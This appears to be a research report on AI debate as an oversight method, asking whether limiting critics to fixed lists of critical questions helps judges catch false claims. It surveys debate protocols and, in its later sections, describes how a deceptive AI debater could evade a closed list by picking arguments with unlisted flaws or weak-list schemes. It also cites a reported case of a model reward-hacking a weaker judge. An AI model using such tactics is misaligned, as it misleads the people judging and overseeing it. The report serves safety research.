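Annotators may disagree about which scheme fits an argument, even when a suitable one exists. In *Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes*, Visser, Lawrence and colleagues report substantial agreement on Walton's schemes, with a kappa of 0.723, but their annotators were specialists using a decision tree and still found some schemes hard to tell apart. Lawrence, Visser and colleagues designed such a tree for Walton's sixty main schemes because earlier collections tended to cover few schemes and have low agreement.

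Visser and colleagues review several of those earlier attempts:

- Annotators with little training, using a different classification, reached a kappa of only 0.1. More training and better guidelines raised it to 0.307.
- A study with just three broad schemes had values from 0.364 to 0.848.
- One researcher began with nine schemes for interviews with schoolchildren and merged them into four categories, apparently just to improve agreement.

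Argument schemes seem especially hard to identify in classroom discussions. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* cites a study by Anthony and Kim, who concluded that coders could identify the schemes only because the authors were present to help. If specialists need this much support, two honest debaters could easily disagree about which list of critical questions applies to an argument.

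### Recognising a scheme and judging an answer

Even with a correct label and a good question, someone still has to decide whether the argument withstands the question. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, found that programs can do well at labelling arguments and badly at making this decision.

Some fallacy detectors read a short text and either name its fallacy or call it valid. Appealing to a talk-show host about the climate is a fallacy, while appealing to a climatologist is a reasonable argument from expert opinion, and the two differ only in the answer to the question about expertise. A good detector should flag the first and pass the second, but the standard test sets rarely test for this. In a sample of 183 valid texts from four of these sets, annotators found only three that correctly used a scheme corresponding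 to one of the eight fallacies under study.

For each fallacious text, Singh and colleagues used a language model to write the missing cases, a sound argument on the same topic with the same scheme and another with a different scheme. A trained classifier had wrongly flagged 16.6 percent of the valid texts in one of the original test sets, but it flagged 58.9 percent of the sound arguments that shared a scheme with a fallacy. When the scheme was different, it usually labelled them with the fallacy that goes with the new scheme. The classifier had learned to recognise patterns of argument but not to tell good uses from bad ones. Three general-purpose language models that were not trained on these test sets showed the same tendency.

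Critics in a closed-list debate would probably handle the labels better than these classifiers, but the judge would face the same difficulty. The judge can learn from a list that expertise matters but must still find out whether this person is an expert.

Other projects use critical questions to evaluate reasoning by AI systems. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a procedure that identifies the scheme in a model's moral argument, puts the matching questions to the model and scores its replies. *TRACE* (2026) measures coverage as the number of questions answered divided by the number that apply. Because only questions on the list count, an argument can score 100 percent and still have a flaw that none of them addresses.

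A writing tutor described in *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) borrows its questioner and judge from Favero and colleagues, but bases its questions on a diagnosis of the particular essay, including weak points that a program has found in the argument. This is closer to Hernández's proposal to separate critical questions from schemes. The judge favours questions that the student can answer without outside research, which is sensible for teaching but would rule out many questions like the one about the postcode on the museum's letter.

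### Whether lists help people find flaws

Walton and colleagues recommend critical questions to students as a memory aid, and there is some evidence that they work as one. Calvo Figueras and Agerri describe a chatbot by Elena Musi and colleagues that teaches people to spot fallacies by showing them critical questions about news stories. Its users became better overall at identifying fallacious arguments. This supports using the questions for teaching, but the users improved at recognising known fallacies, and the result doesn't show whether practice with a list makes people better or worse at noticing something the list omits.

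They also cite a 2014 study by Yi Song and colleagues, in which annotators marked which critical questions appeared in student essays evaluating an argument. These annotations helped predict the essays' grades. Students who raised such questions tended to write better essays, but able students might do both without having seen a list, so the correlation doesn't show that giving someone a list improves their criticism.

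Having no list also has risks. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) reports a pilot study in which GPT-4o simulated conversations between a teacher and a student about faulty arguments. In 90 percent of the conversations, the teacher's single strategy was to suggest considering the broader context and balanced perspectives. Like McCarthy's catch-all question, that advice gives a student little idea of what to check. A student with Walton's six questions for expert opinion would at least have known to ask whether the expert had seen any evidence.

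## Debate rules that limit which challenges are permitted

### From an aid to a rule

A patient who uses Walton's six questions as a checklist loses little if the list has a gap, because he can still mention his stomach ulcer if he thinks of it. In a debate with a closed list, he could not mention the ulcer even if it was the first thing he thought of.

Pragma-dialectics comes closest to using critical questions in this way. In the opening stage of an ideal discussion, the two sides agree on which argument schemes they may use and how to evaluate them (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2019, *Argument schemes: Extending the pragma-dialectical approach*). The model has 15 procedural rules for the moves that follow (Visser, Bex and colleagues, 2011, *Correspondence Between the Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model and the Argument Interchange Format*).

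Agreeing in advance is meant to address an old problem about justification. The philosopher Hans Albert argued that anyone who tries to justify every reason with another must argue in a circle, go on forever or stop at an arbitrary point. Van Eemeren and Garssen reply that a stopping point isn't arbitrary if both sides accept it.

Once the discussion starts, the critic can attack an argument's content or its justifying force, and tests the force by asking the critical questions that go with the scheme. A successful attack on either defeats the argument, so a conclusive defence has to cover both. Taken strictly, these rules make the agreed questions a closed list, because a proponent who has defended both content and force doesn't have to answer any further challenges to the argument.

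But Van Eemeren and Garssen leave some room for other challenges. The two sides may agree at the start to allow sub-discussions about whether to admit new information. The setting, such as a civil lawsuit, can change the questions or add to them. Some of the questions are also very broad. For instance, when someone recommends an action because of its good result, the critic may ask whether people must always do what leads to such a result, which would let the patient mention his ulcer.

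Their main example of an agreed standard is a game of Scrabble in which a player defends a long word by saying that it's in the dictionary. This argument is good if the players agreed to go by the dictionary, bad if they agreed on the *Concise Oxford* and she means *Webster's*, and irrelevant if they agreed to accept only words that all of them know.

In Scrabble, an agreement on the rules settles whether a word counts, because the rules define what counts. The age of a Greek statue, however, doesn't depend on which questions a museum and its critics agreed to ask. The judge in an AI debate usually wants to know a fact like the statue's age, so an agreed list of questions can determine the winner without showing that the winner is right. The list's designer would also impose it on the AI debaters rather than let them negotiate it, much as the game's manufacturer imposes a binding procedure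 in another version of the Scrabble example.

### A dialogue system built on schemes

A computer can't follow an ideal discussion until someone has specified every move. *Argumentation Schemes in Dialogue* (Reed and Walton, 2007) set out to specify the moves for schemes and critical questions. It extended an older kind of formal dialogue, whose rules determine which moves a participant may make, when they may make them, and how each move changes their commitments, which are the statements they have to stand by. The paper added moves that use schemes, rules about when critical questioning can take place, and commitment rules that treat exceptions and assumptions differently.

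Tomić (2007), in *Commentary on Reed & Walton*, criticises Reed and Walton's rule that an argument is temporarily defeated as soon as the hearer asks a critical question. Tomić thinks a question doesn't contain enough information to defeat an argument. She would call the argument defeated only after the speaker has denied the point in question or declined to commit to it. If Reed and Walton's rule applied in an AI debate, a critic could temporarily defeat any argument just by asking a critical question, and a short list of permitted questions would at least limit how often this could happen.

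The other feature is a commitment rule from a deductive system that Walton published in 1984. It stops a hearer from withdrawing a commitment if the speaker has shown that it follows immediately from the hearer's other commitments. Tomić illustrates the problem with an invented conversation. Stefan tells Håkan not to eat sugar because a nutrition expert, Arthur Basie, says it's harmful. Håkan agrees that Basie is reliable and a credible expert in the right field, and that other researchers have reached the same conclusion. The rule then requires Håkan to accept that he should avoid sugar.

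But Håkan has also read research by Lester Davis, who agrees with Basie about the harms and adds that sugar stimulates intellectual work, which is good for health. Håkan cares more about this benefit than about a slight addiction, so he keeps eating chocolate cake. Asking whether other experts agree wouldn't have revealed the benefit, because Davis agrees with Basie. Tomić concludes that Håkan may reasonably withdraw his commitment and that the rule needs changing.

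A defender of the rule could say that a defeasible conclusion never follows immediately from anything. Håkan would then not have to concede, but the rule would have no effect on the arguments for which Reed and Walton designed the system. The example suggests that the harm comes from combining a list of questions with a duty to concede once the list is finished. Reed and Walton's system doesn't restrict the hearer to critical questions, because it also allows a separate move called a challenge, but a system with that restriction could exclude objections like Håkan's.

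Tomić also points out that the answers to critical questions may conflict. An expert may be credible but personally unreliable, and the two sides may disagree about which matters more. The system has no procedure for resolving this, so anyone who closes a list would also have to tell the judge how to weigh conflicting answers.

### What a smaller set of challenges does

A simple model shows the effect of closing the list. Suppose Alice defends a false claim. She chooses an argument x, and Bob answers with a challenge m from the set M of permitted challenges. Let p(x, m) be the probability that the judge then rejects her claim. If Bob always picks his best challenge, he catches her with probability max p(x, m), where the maximum is over the challenges in M. Alice knows this and picks the argument for which it is lowest. So the probability of catching a false claim is

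v(M) = min over x of [ max over m in M of p(x, m) ].

Suppose that the Getty's statue is a forgery, and that Alice can defend its authenticity by citing either the geologist who examined the stone or an archivist who says the ownership papers are genuine. Bob can point to experts who disagree, or to the postcode that didn't exist when the letter was supposedly written. The probabilities in the table are invented.

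| Alice's argument | Bob cites other experts | Bob cites the postcode |
|---|---|---|
| The geologist on the stone | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The archivist on the papers | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If Bob may only cite other experts, Alice relies on the archivist, whom no other expert has contradicted, and Bob catches her 10 percent of the time. If he may also mention the postcode, the archivist becomes her worse option, so she switches to the geologist, and Bob catches her 80 percent of the time. Being allowed to mention the postcode helps Bob even though he never does, because Alice avoids the argument it would defeat.

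Adding challenges can never lower v(M) as long as p(x, m) stays the same. For each argument, the maximum over the enlarged set is at least as high as the maximum over the original. This holds for every argument, so it holds for whichever one Alice picks. So if the judge's reactions are fixed, a closed list can't catch more lies than free criticism, and it may catch far fewer.

For true claims, the same reasoning favours the closed list. Suppose the statue is genuine and Bob is trying to mislead the judge. Let w(M) be the probability that the judge wrongly rejects the claim when Alice defends it as well as she can. Adding challenges can't lower w(M) either, and may raise it if one of them is an irrelevant but damaging story about the dealer who sold the statue.

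Suppose w(M), the share of true claims that the judge wrongly rejects, is 0.1 with the closed list and 0.3 with the larger set. Suppose also that the judge accepts 90 percent of false claims with the closed list and 20 percent with the larger set. If one claim in five is false, the judge makes a mistake in 26 percent of debates with the closed list and 28 percent with the larger set, so the closed list does slightly better even though the judge accepts far more false claims. If one claim in four is false, the larger set does better, because the judge makes a mistake in 27.5 percent of debates with it and 30 percent with the closed list.

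However, developers would also use debates to train the debaters, so the number of mistakes isn't all that matters. With the closed list in this example, Alice wins 90 percent of the time whether she lies or tells the truth, so training gives her no reason to be truthful, and the share of false claims might rise above one in five. With the larger set, she wins 70 percent of the time with a true claim and 20 percent with a false one. A debate designed to reward honesty needs v(M) to be well above w(M), which is a stricter test than a low error rate.

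The model assumes that Bob always finds his best challenge. A real critic with unlimited options may overlook a good one, and a list could help him find it. This is a reason to give him the list, but not to forbid challenges that aren't on it.

### The case for a closed list

A closed list of six questions can stop a critic from stalling with endless questions about the geologist's honesty, provided that the rules also limit how long answers can keep introducing new arguments. With three rounds and a new expert in every answer, the critic can ask at most the 258 questions calculated earlier. But a simple cap on the number of statements, like the one in the 2018 debate game, also prevents stalling and doesn't restrict what the statements are about.

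The judge's workload is a better reason to close the list. A judge who faces only six kinds of challenge can get written guidance and practice on each, and may become better at assessing them. The assumption that p(x, m) stays the same would then fail, so a closed list can catch more lies than free criticism. Suppose the judge recognises a valid objection 90 percent of the time when there are six kinds, and 70 percent of the time when there is no limit. If every argument for a false claim has a flaw that one of the six covers, closing the list raises v(M) from 0.7 to 0.9. But if one argument has only flaws that the list omits, Alice can use it, and v(M) falls to the rate at which the judge rejects that argument without a valid objection.

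It is uncertain how much guidance would help. Singh and colleagues' classifiers learned to recognise a scheme but not to tell sound uses of it from unsound ones. A judge might similarly learn that a challenge is about expertise and still not know whether the expert has enough expertise.

Closed lists are also easier to audit. With six challenges and 200 test arguments, a developer can measure the judge's reaction to all 1,200 combinations, which is impossible if Bob can say anything. The audit could reveal that the judge nearly always sides with Bob when he questions someone's honesty. An audit can show that a list is bad, but good results don't show that it is safe, because Alice isn't limited to the test arguments and the true v(M) may be lower than the lowest catch rate among them.

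### When pointing at one step is enough

A short list of permitted challenges does no harm if every argument for a false claim fails against at least one of them and every true claim has an argument that withstands them all. Researchers have designed debate protocols with very few permitted moves that meet these conditions, or weaker versions of them, under certain assumptions. Neither these protocols nor the 2018 game restrict critics to critical questions, so this report treats a debate limited to Walton's lists as a hypothetical design.

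Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider tasks with step-by-step instructions, some of which require human judgement. The simplest version of their protocol goes like this:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the parts of Alice's record on which it depends.
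3. The judge reads only those parts and checks that one step. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

Bob can't say anything else, but he doesn't need to. The instructions determine the answer, so if Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps is wrong. Bob can find that step by carrying out the instructions himself. If all her steps are correct, every challenge fails. In the model, M contains one challenge for each step, v(M) is 1, and w(M) is 0.

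The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does little more work than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge makes the same number of human judgements however many steps the task has. A developer could therefore train a model to write long contracts while showing human raters only a few sentences of each.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version for steps on which people may disagree. At each step, Alice states how likely a human is to answer yes, and Bob can stop the debate if he thinks her figure is wrong. The judge then puts the question to human raters many times and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's figure. An honest Alice with a true claim wins at least 60 percent of the time, and a dishonest Alice with a false claim wins at most 40 percent against an honest Bob. Repeating the debate and taking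 the majority result widens the gap.

This guarantee requires that small changes in human judgement don't add up to a large change in the answer. More precisely, if the probability of a yes changes by at most δ for every question, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The number of judgements needed doesn't depend on the number of steps, but it grows with K². With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 would require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, although a practical system would presumably use far fewer.

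The protocol also assumes that a person with enough time could check Alice's whole record and that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. The theorem treats those judgements as the standard of correctness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to judges who are wrong about some questions.

In the protocol, a wrong answer guarantees a wrong step, and Bob can challenge any step. No comparable theorem exists for critical questions. Godden and Walton concede that an argument can fail even if the proponent has answered every critical question well, so a false conclusion doesn't guarantee that any of the listed questions has a bad answer.

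### When the plan omits a step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate their protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She gives the debaters a plan:

1. Search the literature for studies.
2. Leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results with a standard statistical model.
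4. Measure what explains the differences between studies.

Suppose Alice leaves out a study and says that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and nobody has to check the rest of her work. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.

Suppose that most researchers who found no benefit from caffeine never published their results. The plan doesn't mention unpublished trials, so Alice can follow it perfectly and still wrongly conclude that caffeine helps. Bob may know about the unpublished trials, but he can't name a step she got wrong. He could dispute the search, but she searched the literature as the plan required.

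This doesn't contradict the theorem, which defines the correct answer as whatever the instructions lead to when someone follows them properly. But the guarantee is only as good as those instructions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that once training is over, users should trust Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't object. Here the rules give Bob no way to object, and a user could easily mistake his silence for agreement.

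In another version, Alice writes the plan herself and justifies it step by step. The researcher's instructions are to check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and to carry out the plan. This gives Bob more to challenge, but whether he can challenge an omission depends on what the justification contains. If Alice only explains why each of her four steps is sound, every line may be true despite the omission. If she also has to write "these steps are enough to answer the question", the omission makes that line false, and Bob can name it.

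A developer who uses this protocol should require Alice to claim that her plan is sufficient. That claim has the same drawback as McCarthy's question about whether anything would prevent a crossing, because it covers every omission without identifying any. Bob may know exactly what is missing, but the protocol only lets him point to the line that makes the claim, not explain what is wrong with it. Raters who don't think of unpublished trials might well accept the claim.

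### Flaws that nobody can find

Writing out every step is impractical for very long arguments. The alternative is a recursive debate, in which Alice divides her claim into smaller claims, Bob picks one to dispute, and they repeat this with the disputed claim until the judge can check the one that remains. The judge sees only one path through the argument, but Bob has to know which path leads to the mistake.

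In 2020, Beth Barnes described a way debate can fail that researchers now call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains it with prime numbers. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test which shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. Both debaters therefore know that Alice is wrong about at least one range, but not which one.

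If exactly one of ten claims is false in each round and Bob can't work out which, he has a one in ten chance of picking it, and a one in a thousand chance of reaching the mistake after three rounds. The model's v(M) would still be 1, since there is always a winning choice. A set of permitted challenges can therefore cover every flaw and still be little use to a critic with limited computing power.

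In this example, the restriction on Bob's moves makes things worse. He could refute Alice immediately by reporting the result of the fast test, as he could in the 2018 game, but here he may only pick a range. Letting debaters say anything wouldn't solve the problem in general, though, because some obfuscated arguments may have no short refutation that either debater can find.

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, Alice divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to say where the mistake is. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right, and the gain is proportional to his error. In the last round, the judge compares the estimate with human judgement.

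Suppose again that one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one and correctly say that his estimate is too low, but it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the mistake again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 1 point, so she gains very little by hiding a mistake that she can't find either.

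The protocol has two guarantees. An honest Alice does well against any Bob if she can answer all the smaller questions correctly and her argument is stable. If Alice uses a dishonest strategy, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low and doesn't need much more computation than hers. The second guarantee holds even if Alice's argument is unstable or obfuscated, but only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy depends on Alice's.

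An argument is stable if small errors in its parts can't add up to a large error in its conclusion. If each smaller answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. A 100-step mathematical proof does badly by this standard. If exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, each step has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong, but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 100. The protocol can reject a correct argument of this kind because it can't distinguish the argument from an obfuscated one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original version's main theorem, which was caused by how that version defined stability.

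Bob's workload also limits the protocol, because the bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims Alice divides each claim into. When q is 10, this factor is more than a billion, so q has to stay small.

Even giving probability estimates doesn't help Bob when Alice leaves something out. Suppose Alice divides her claim about caffeine into smaller claims about published trials, all of them true. If Bob suspects that the main claim is false and gives it a low probability, that estimate will be inconsistent with his high estimates for the smaller claims. Alice then gains by saying that his estimate for the main claim is too low. If he lowers the other estimates to match, human judges will eventually contradict him. The theorem assumes that correct answers to the smaller questions always lead to a correct answer to the main one, which rules this situation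 out. When that assumption fails, Bob does better by giving the false main claim a high probability.

### Checking how fragile an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, presents a protocol that works for the same stable arguments and gives Bob two moves. Alice again divides her claim into smaller claims, but she now also says which of them are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of these answers, in which case Alice loses, or pick one answer, in which case the debate continues about that answer.

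In one example, everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them meet that standard. If her conclusion is wrong, at least 17 of the 66 must be bad, so Bob has roughly a one in four chance of finding a bad one by picking at random, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 meet the standard, one bad paper among them would be enough to overturn her conclusion. Bob would then have to check all 50, so he objects that her argument is too fragile.

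Li and colleagues make this precise with fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability number ρ. Each of Alice's answers gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of answers whose reversal would overturn her conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the lowest possible total weight across all her answers.

| Alice's argument | Answers that must be wrong for the conclusion to fail | ρ |
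|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | At least 17 of the 66 | 66/17, or about 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | At least 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | At least 1 of the 99 | 99 |

Bob picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, reversing all her wrong answers would overturn it, so those answers have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ. So he picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

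With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is one in 64, and about 190 debates would catch a false claim with 95 percent probability. Checking everything would mean checking 99³ items, nearly a million.

This guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it holds for every question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that, in this kind of recursive debate, no protocol that relies only on human judgements, without access to the process that produces them, can do substantially better. The drawback is again that Alice loses if she can defend a true claim only with a fragile argument.

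Walton's lists contain nothing like the objection about fragility, which Bob can raise against an argument on any subject without alleging that a particular answer is wrong. Because he can either raise this objection or pick an answer to dispute, he has a way to deal with any false claim that depends on at least one false answer.

A false claim can also rest on true answers if the rule for combining them is bad. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on this rule at the start and that it gives the correct result whenever the smaller answers are correct. Suppose the claim is that caffeine helps students learn, and 66 of 99 published trials support it, but hundreds of unpublished trials found nothing. Bob can't object that the argument is fragile, because it would still hold if it lost 16 trials. Alice has told the truth about every trial he could pick, so he has no chance of catching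 her. The rule can reject some ways of dividing up a claim, so its designers could make it reject evidence that leaves out unpublished trials, but only if they think of this before the debate starts.

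## How a deceptive debater could exploit a closed list

In the caffeine example, Alice misleads the judge without telling a single lie, because every statement that Bob could dispute is true. A debate limited to critical questions could give her the same advantage. The argument that it would goes like this:

1. Some false claims have a supporting argument whose only flaws are ones that no question on the list covers.
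2. A proponent who wants to win can find such an argument.
3. The rules stop the critic from naming the flaw.
4. The judge won't notice the flaw without help.
5. So the proponent can win the debate with a false claim.

The first premise requires more than a gap in the list. If an argument has both a listed flaw and an unlisted one, Bob can attack the listed one. So Alice needs an argument that has a good answer to every question on the list and still fails.

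### Six good answers about a bridge

Suppose a builder wants approval for a new bridge. Alice argues that it will hold forty-tonne lorries because an experienced engineer says so. The builder tested forty samples of the steel and found thirty strong enough and ten too weak. He sent the thirty good results to the engineer and four of her colleagues without mentioning the other ten. All five did careful calculations and concluded that the bridge would hold. It won't, because of the weak steel, and both debaters know this.

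| Critical question | Alice's answer |
|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is the engineer as an expert source? | She has designed bridges for thirty years, and other engineers respect her work. |
| Field: is she an expert in the right field? | Yes, what a bridge can carry is a matter for structural engineers. |
| Opinion: what did she assert? | She wrote that this bridge will hold forty-tonne lorries. |
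| Trustworthiness: is she personally reliable? | She is honest and careful, and has no stake in the bridge. |
| Consistency: do other experts agree? | Four other engineers did their own calculations and reached the same conclusion. |
| Backup evidence: did she rely on evidence? | Yes, on laboratory tests of the bridge's steel. |

Every answer is true and supports Alice, but the argument still fails because the engineer's opinion depends on results that the builder selected for being good. The engineer did nothing unusual by using them. Godden and Walton (2006), in *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence*, point out that American courts let expert witnesses rely on data they didn't gather, such as a laboratory report.

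The answer about consistency is especially misleading because five engineers seem much more convincing than one. *Evidence as Opinions of Experts* (2013) notes that a standard mathematical method for combining expert opinions assumes that the experts have independent sources of evidence. Suppose the judge has no initial view and each engineer is right 95 percent of the time. If the engineers made mistakes independently and all five agreed, the chance that they were wrong would be about one in 2.5 million. If their mistakes come only from data they share, they are right or wrong together, and the chance is still one in twenty. Even that is too low here, because the builder deliberately left out the bad results.

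Other lists for expert sources have the same gap. Mark Battersby suggests asking whether the claim comes from a reliable field, whether the relevant experts agree, whether it has been peer-reviewed and whether evidence supports it. The engineer's report could pass all four tests, because reviewers would see the same thirty results.

An AI debater usually can't plant evidence as the builder did, but experts sometimes come to share a weak source without anyone planning it. In 1923 an American court, deciding whether to admit the results of an early lie detector, ruled that the principle behind an expert's testimony must be generally accepted in its field. Godden and Walton quote a later critic of this rule, who warned that much knowledge "slips into general acceptance without any careful examination". Even in mathematics, according to *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical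 Practice* (2020), some widely used results have no clear source in the literature. Most such beliefs may well be true, but Alice only has to find one that is false.

### Reading the evidence question generously

A defender of the list could reply that the backup evidence question already covers the flaw. On a generous reading, the question is whether there is good evidence for the claim, and thirty results picked from forty are not good evidence. The strength of this reply depends on how the question is worded. Walton, Reed and Macagno's version is about what the expert relied on. *Enacting Social Argumentative Machines in Semantic Wikipedia* (2013) gives the question as "Is A supported by evidence?", which is about the claim itself, so Bob has a better case for answering "no" to this version.

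But if Bob may read the question this broadly, the list allows almost any challenge. The postcode on the museum's letter and the patient's stomach ulcer are also reasons to say that the evidence, taken as a whole, doesn't support the claim. The judge would then no longer be able to prepare for just a few familiar kinds of challenge.

The rules could instead fix what each question means. On a narrow reading, Alice's answer about laboratory tests is enough, and she wins. On a wider reading, such as "Did the expert see all the test results?", Bob can expose the builder, but Alice can look for another argument. Suppose all forty samples were strong and the engineers saw every result, but the builder then switched to a cheaper steel without telling them. Nobody hid a test result, so Alice can give a good answer to the wider question too.

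Wording the critical questions precisely can still be worthwhile. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* suggests revising them to account for transferability, a property proposed by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. Transferability may separate the proofs that safely support an appeal to expert opinion from those that don't. The revision could close a known gap in one field, but Alice could still use other gaps.

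A third possibility is to let the judge decide what a question covers when the debaters disagree. Bob would then have to explain why the withheld results matter, so the judge would hear about them even if the ruling went against him. This would help Bob, but only because arguing about the rules would let him make a point that the list forbids.

Bob also needs to be able to add facts when he asks a question. If he can only ask whether the engineer saw all the results, Alice can truthfully reply that the engineer used every result she received, and Bob can't point out that there were ten more.

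A designer might also relax the rules by letting Bob argue separately for the opposite conclusion, while still limiting his challenges to Alice's argument. Bob could then argue that the bridge will fail because ten samples were weak. But suppose he knew only that the builder had thrown some results away unread. He would have a good reason to distrust the engineer's conclusion but hardly any reason to say that the bridge will fail. This kind of flaw is purely an undercutter, so being allowed to argue for the opposite conclusion wouldn't help him much.

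### Common flaws and chosen flaws

*Enacting Social Argumentative Machines in Semantic Wikipedia* describes critical questions as "a subset from the most encountered possible counter-arguments". Choosing questions by how common they are is sensible for people who argue in good faith. A student or a patient could be very happy with a list that covered 95 percent of the flaws in good-faith arguments.

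Alice, however, can choose which argument the judge sees. Suppose she drafts n arguments for a false claim, each with one flaw, and each kind of flaw is as common in her drafts as in ordinary arguments. The chance that at least one draft has an unlisted flaw is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for this list, and 1 − 0.99ⁿ for a list that covers 99 percent of the flaws in ordinary arguments.

| Drafts | At least one escapes the 95% list | At least one escapes the 99% list |
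|---|---|---|
| 14 | 51% | 13% |
| 45 | 90% | 36% |
| 90 | 99% | 60% |
| 459 | Almost 100% | 99% |

Alice can read the list, so she knows which of her drafts contain only flaws it doesn't cover. If she always submits one of those, the list catches none of her false claims, although it still covers 95 or 99 percent of natural flaws. With 99 percent coverage instead of 95, she has to write about five times as many drafts to find one, which is easy for a language model.

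These figures depend on each draft having only one flaw. If a typical draft has three independent flaws, only one draft in 8,000 escapes the 95 percent list, and Alice needs about 5,500 drafts for an even chance. But she doesn't have to draft at random. If she knows the six questions, she can look for experts who all used the same data.

Alice can also make such arguments without intending to deceive, because training can produce them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report a Google DeepMind experiment on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained a language model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it according to a weaker model's verdicts. Without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems rose at first and then fell as it learned to write wrong solutions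 that the weaker model accepted.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that this happened in every set-up they tried. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. A published list of questions is also fixed. If an argument's only flaw isn't on the list, Bob can't warn the judge about it, so Alice is in much the same position as the model with no opponent.

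A list with gaps can also give the judge false confidence. Suppose one claim in five is false and every true claim gets good answers to all the questions. If the questions catch 95 percent of false claims, only about 1 percent of the claims that pass are false. If Alice always defends false claims with arguments the questions don't catch, 20 percent of the claims that pass are false, the same share as before the questioning. The judge then learns nothing from six good answers, but a judge who knows how well the list works on ordinary arguments will still find them reassuring.

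### Choosing the scheme with the weakest list

Alice can also choose which kind of argument to make. Nearly half of the schemes in Walton, Reed and Macagno's compendium have no critical questions, so a critic limited to listed questions couldn't challenge arguments that use them. A designer would presumably ban those schemes, but Alice could still look among the rest for the one whose questions are easiest to answer.

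Suppose two of the five engineers find out about the missing results and say the bridge is unsafe. Bob can now use the consistency question, so Alice drops the appeal to expert opinion. She instead cites the site foreman, who has handled the steel every day and honestly says it is sound. This is an argument from position to know, whose list has no question about other sources. Bob can dispute how much a foreman can tell about steel by handling it, but he can't mention the two engineers.

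Averaging coverage across schemes is therefore also misleading. If ten lists each cover 95 percent of natural flaws and an eleventh covers 60 percent, the average is about 92 percent, but Alice will use the eleventh list's scheme whenever she can. The formula for restricted challenges represents this choice as the minimum over her possible arguments.

Bob might object that the foreman's testimony is really an appeal to expertise. The rules would have to allow that objection, and the judge would have to decide a question that even specialists using a decision tree sometimes disagree about.

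### When truth wins in a formal model

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model for working out what a debate loses when its rules forbid a challenge. The rules include a function that takes the question, the answers and everything said so far, and returns the set of statements a debater may make next. A closed list is one way to define this function.

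One way to judge a debate is by its error, which is how far the winning answer is from the truth when both debaters play as well as they can. A guarantee may keep the error small in every possible state of the world, or only on average. The 95 percent figure is weaker than either guarantee because it describes people who weren't trying to get past the list.

In the simplest version of the model, a long list of features describes the world, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. The debaters take turns truthfully revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The judge then works out the most reasonable estimate of the answer from what they have revealed.

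If the answer depends on at most N features, the honest debater can reveal all of them alone, so the debate reaches the correct answer. If it depends on N + 1, the error can be as large as 1, the maximum, in the worst case and one half on average. A single missing feature can matter this much because the other debater will never reveal it.

In this model a debater may reveal any feature that nobody has revealed. A closed list would forbid revealing some features. Suppose the bridge is safe only if the engineers calculated correctly (W₁ = 1) and the builder gave them all his results (W₂ = 1). The rules allow statements about W₁ but not W₂, and the judge knows from experience that builders hand over all their results 95 percent of the time. In this case the calculations are correct, but the builder left out some results (W₂ = 0). Once Alice has revealed that W₁ = 1, the judge puts the probability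 that the bridge is safe at 0.95. The correct probability is 0, so the error is 0.95. More rounds wouldn't reduce it, because nobody may mention W₂.

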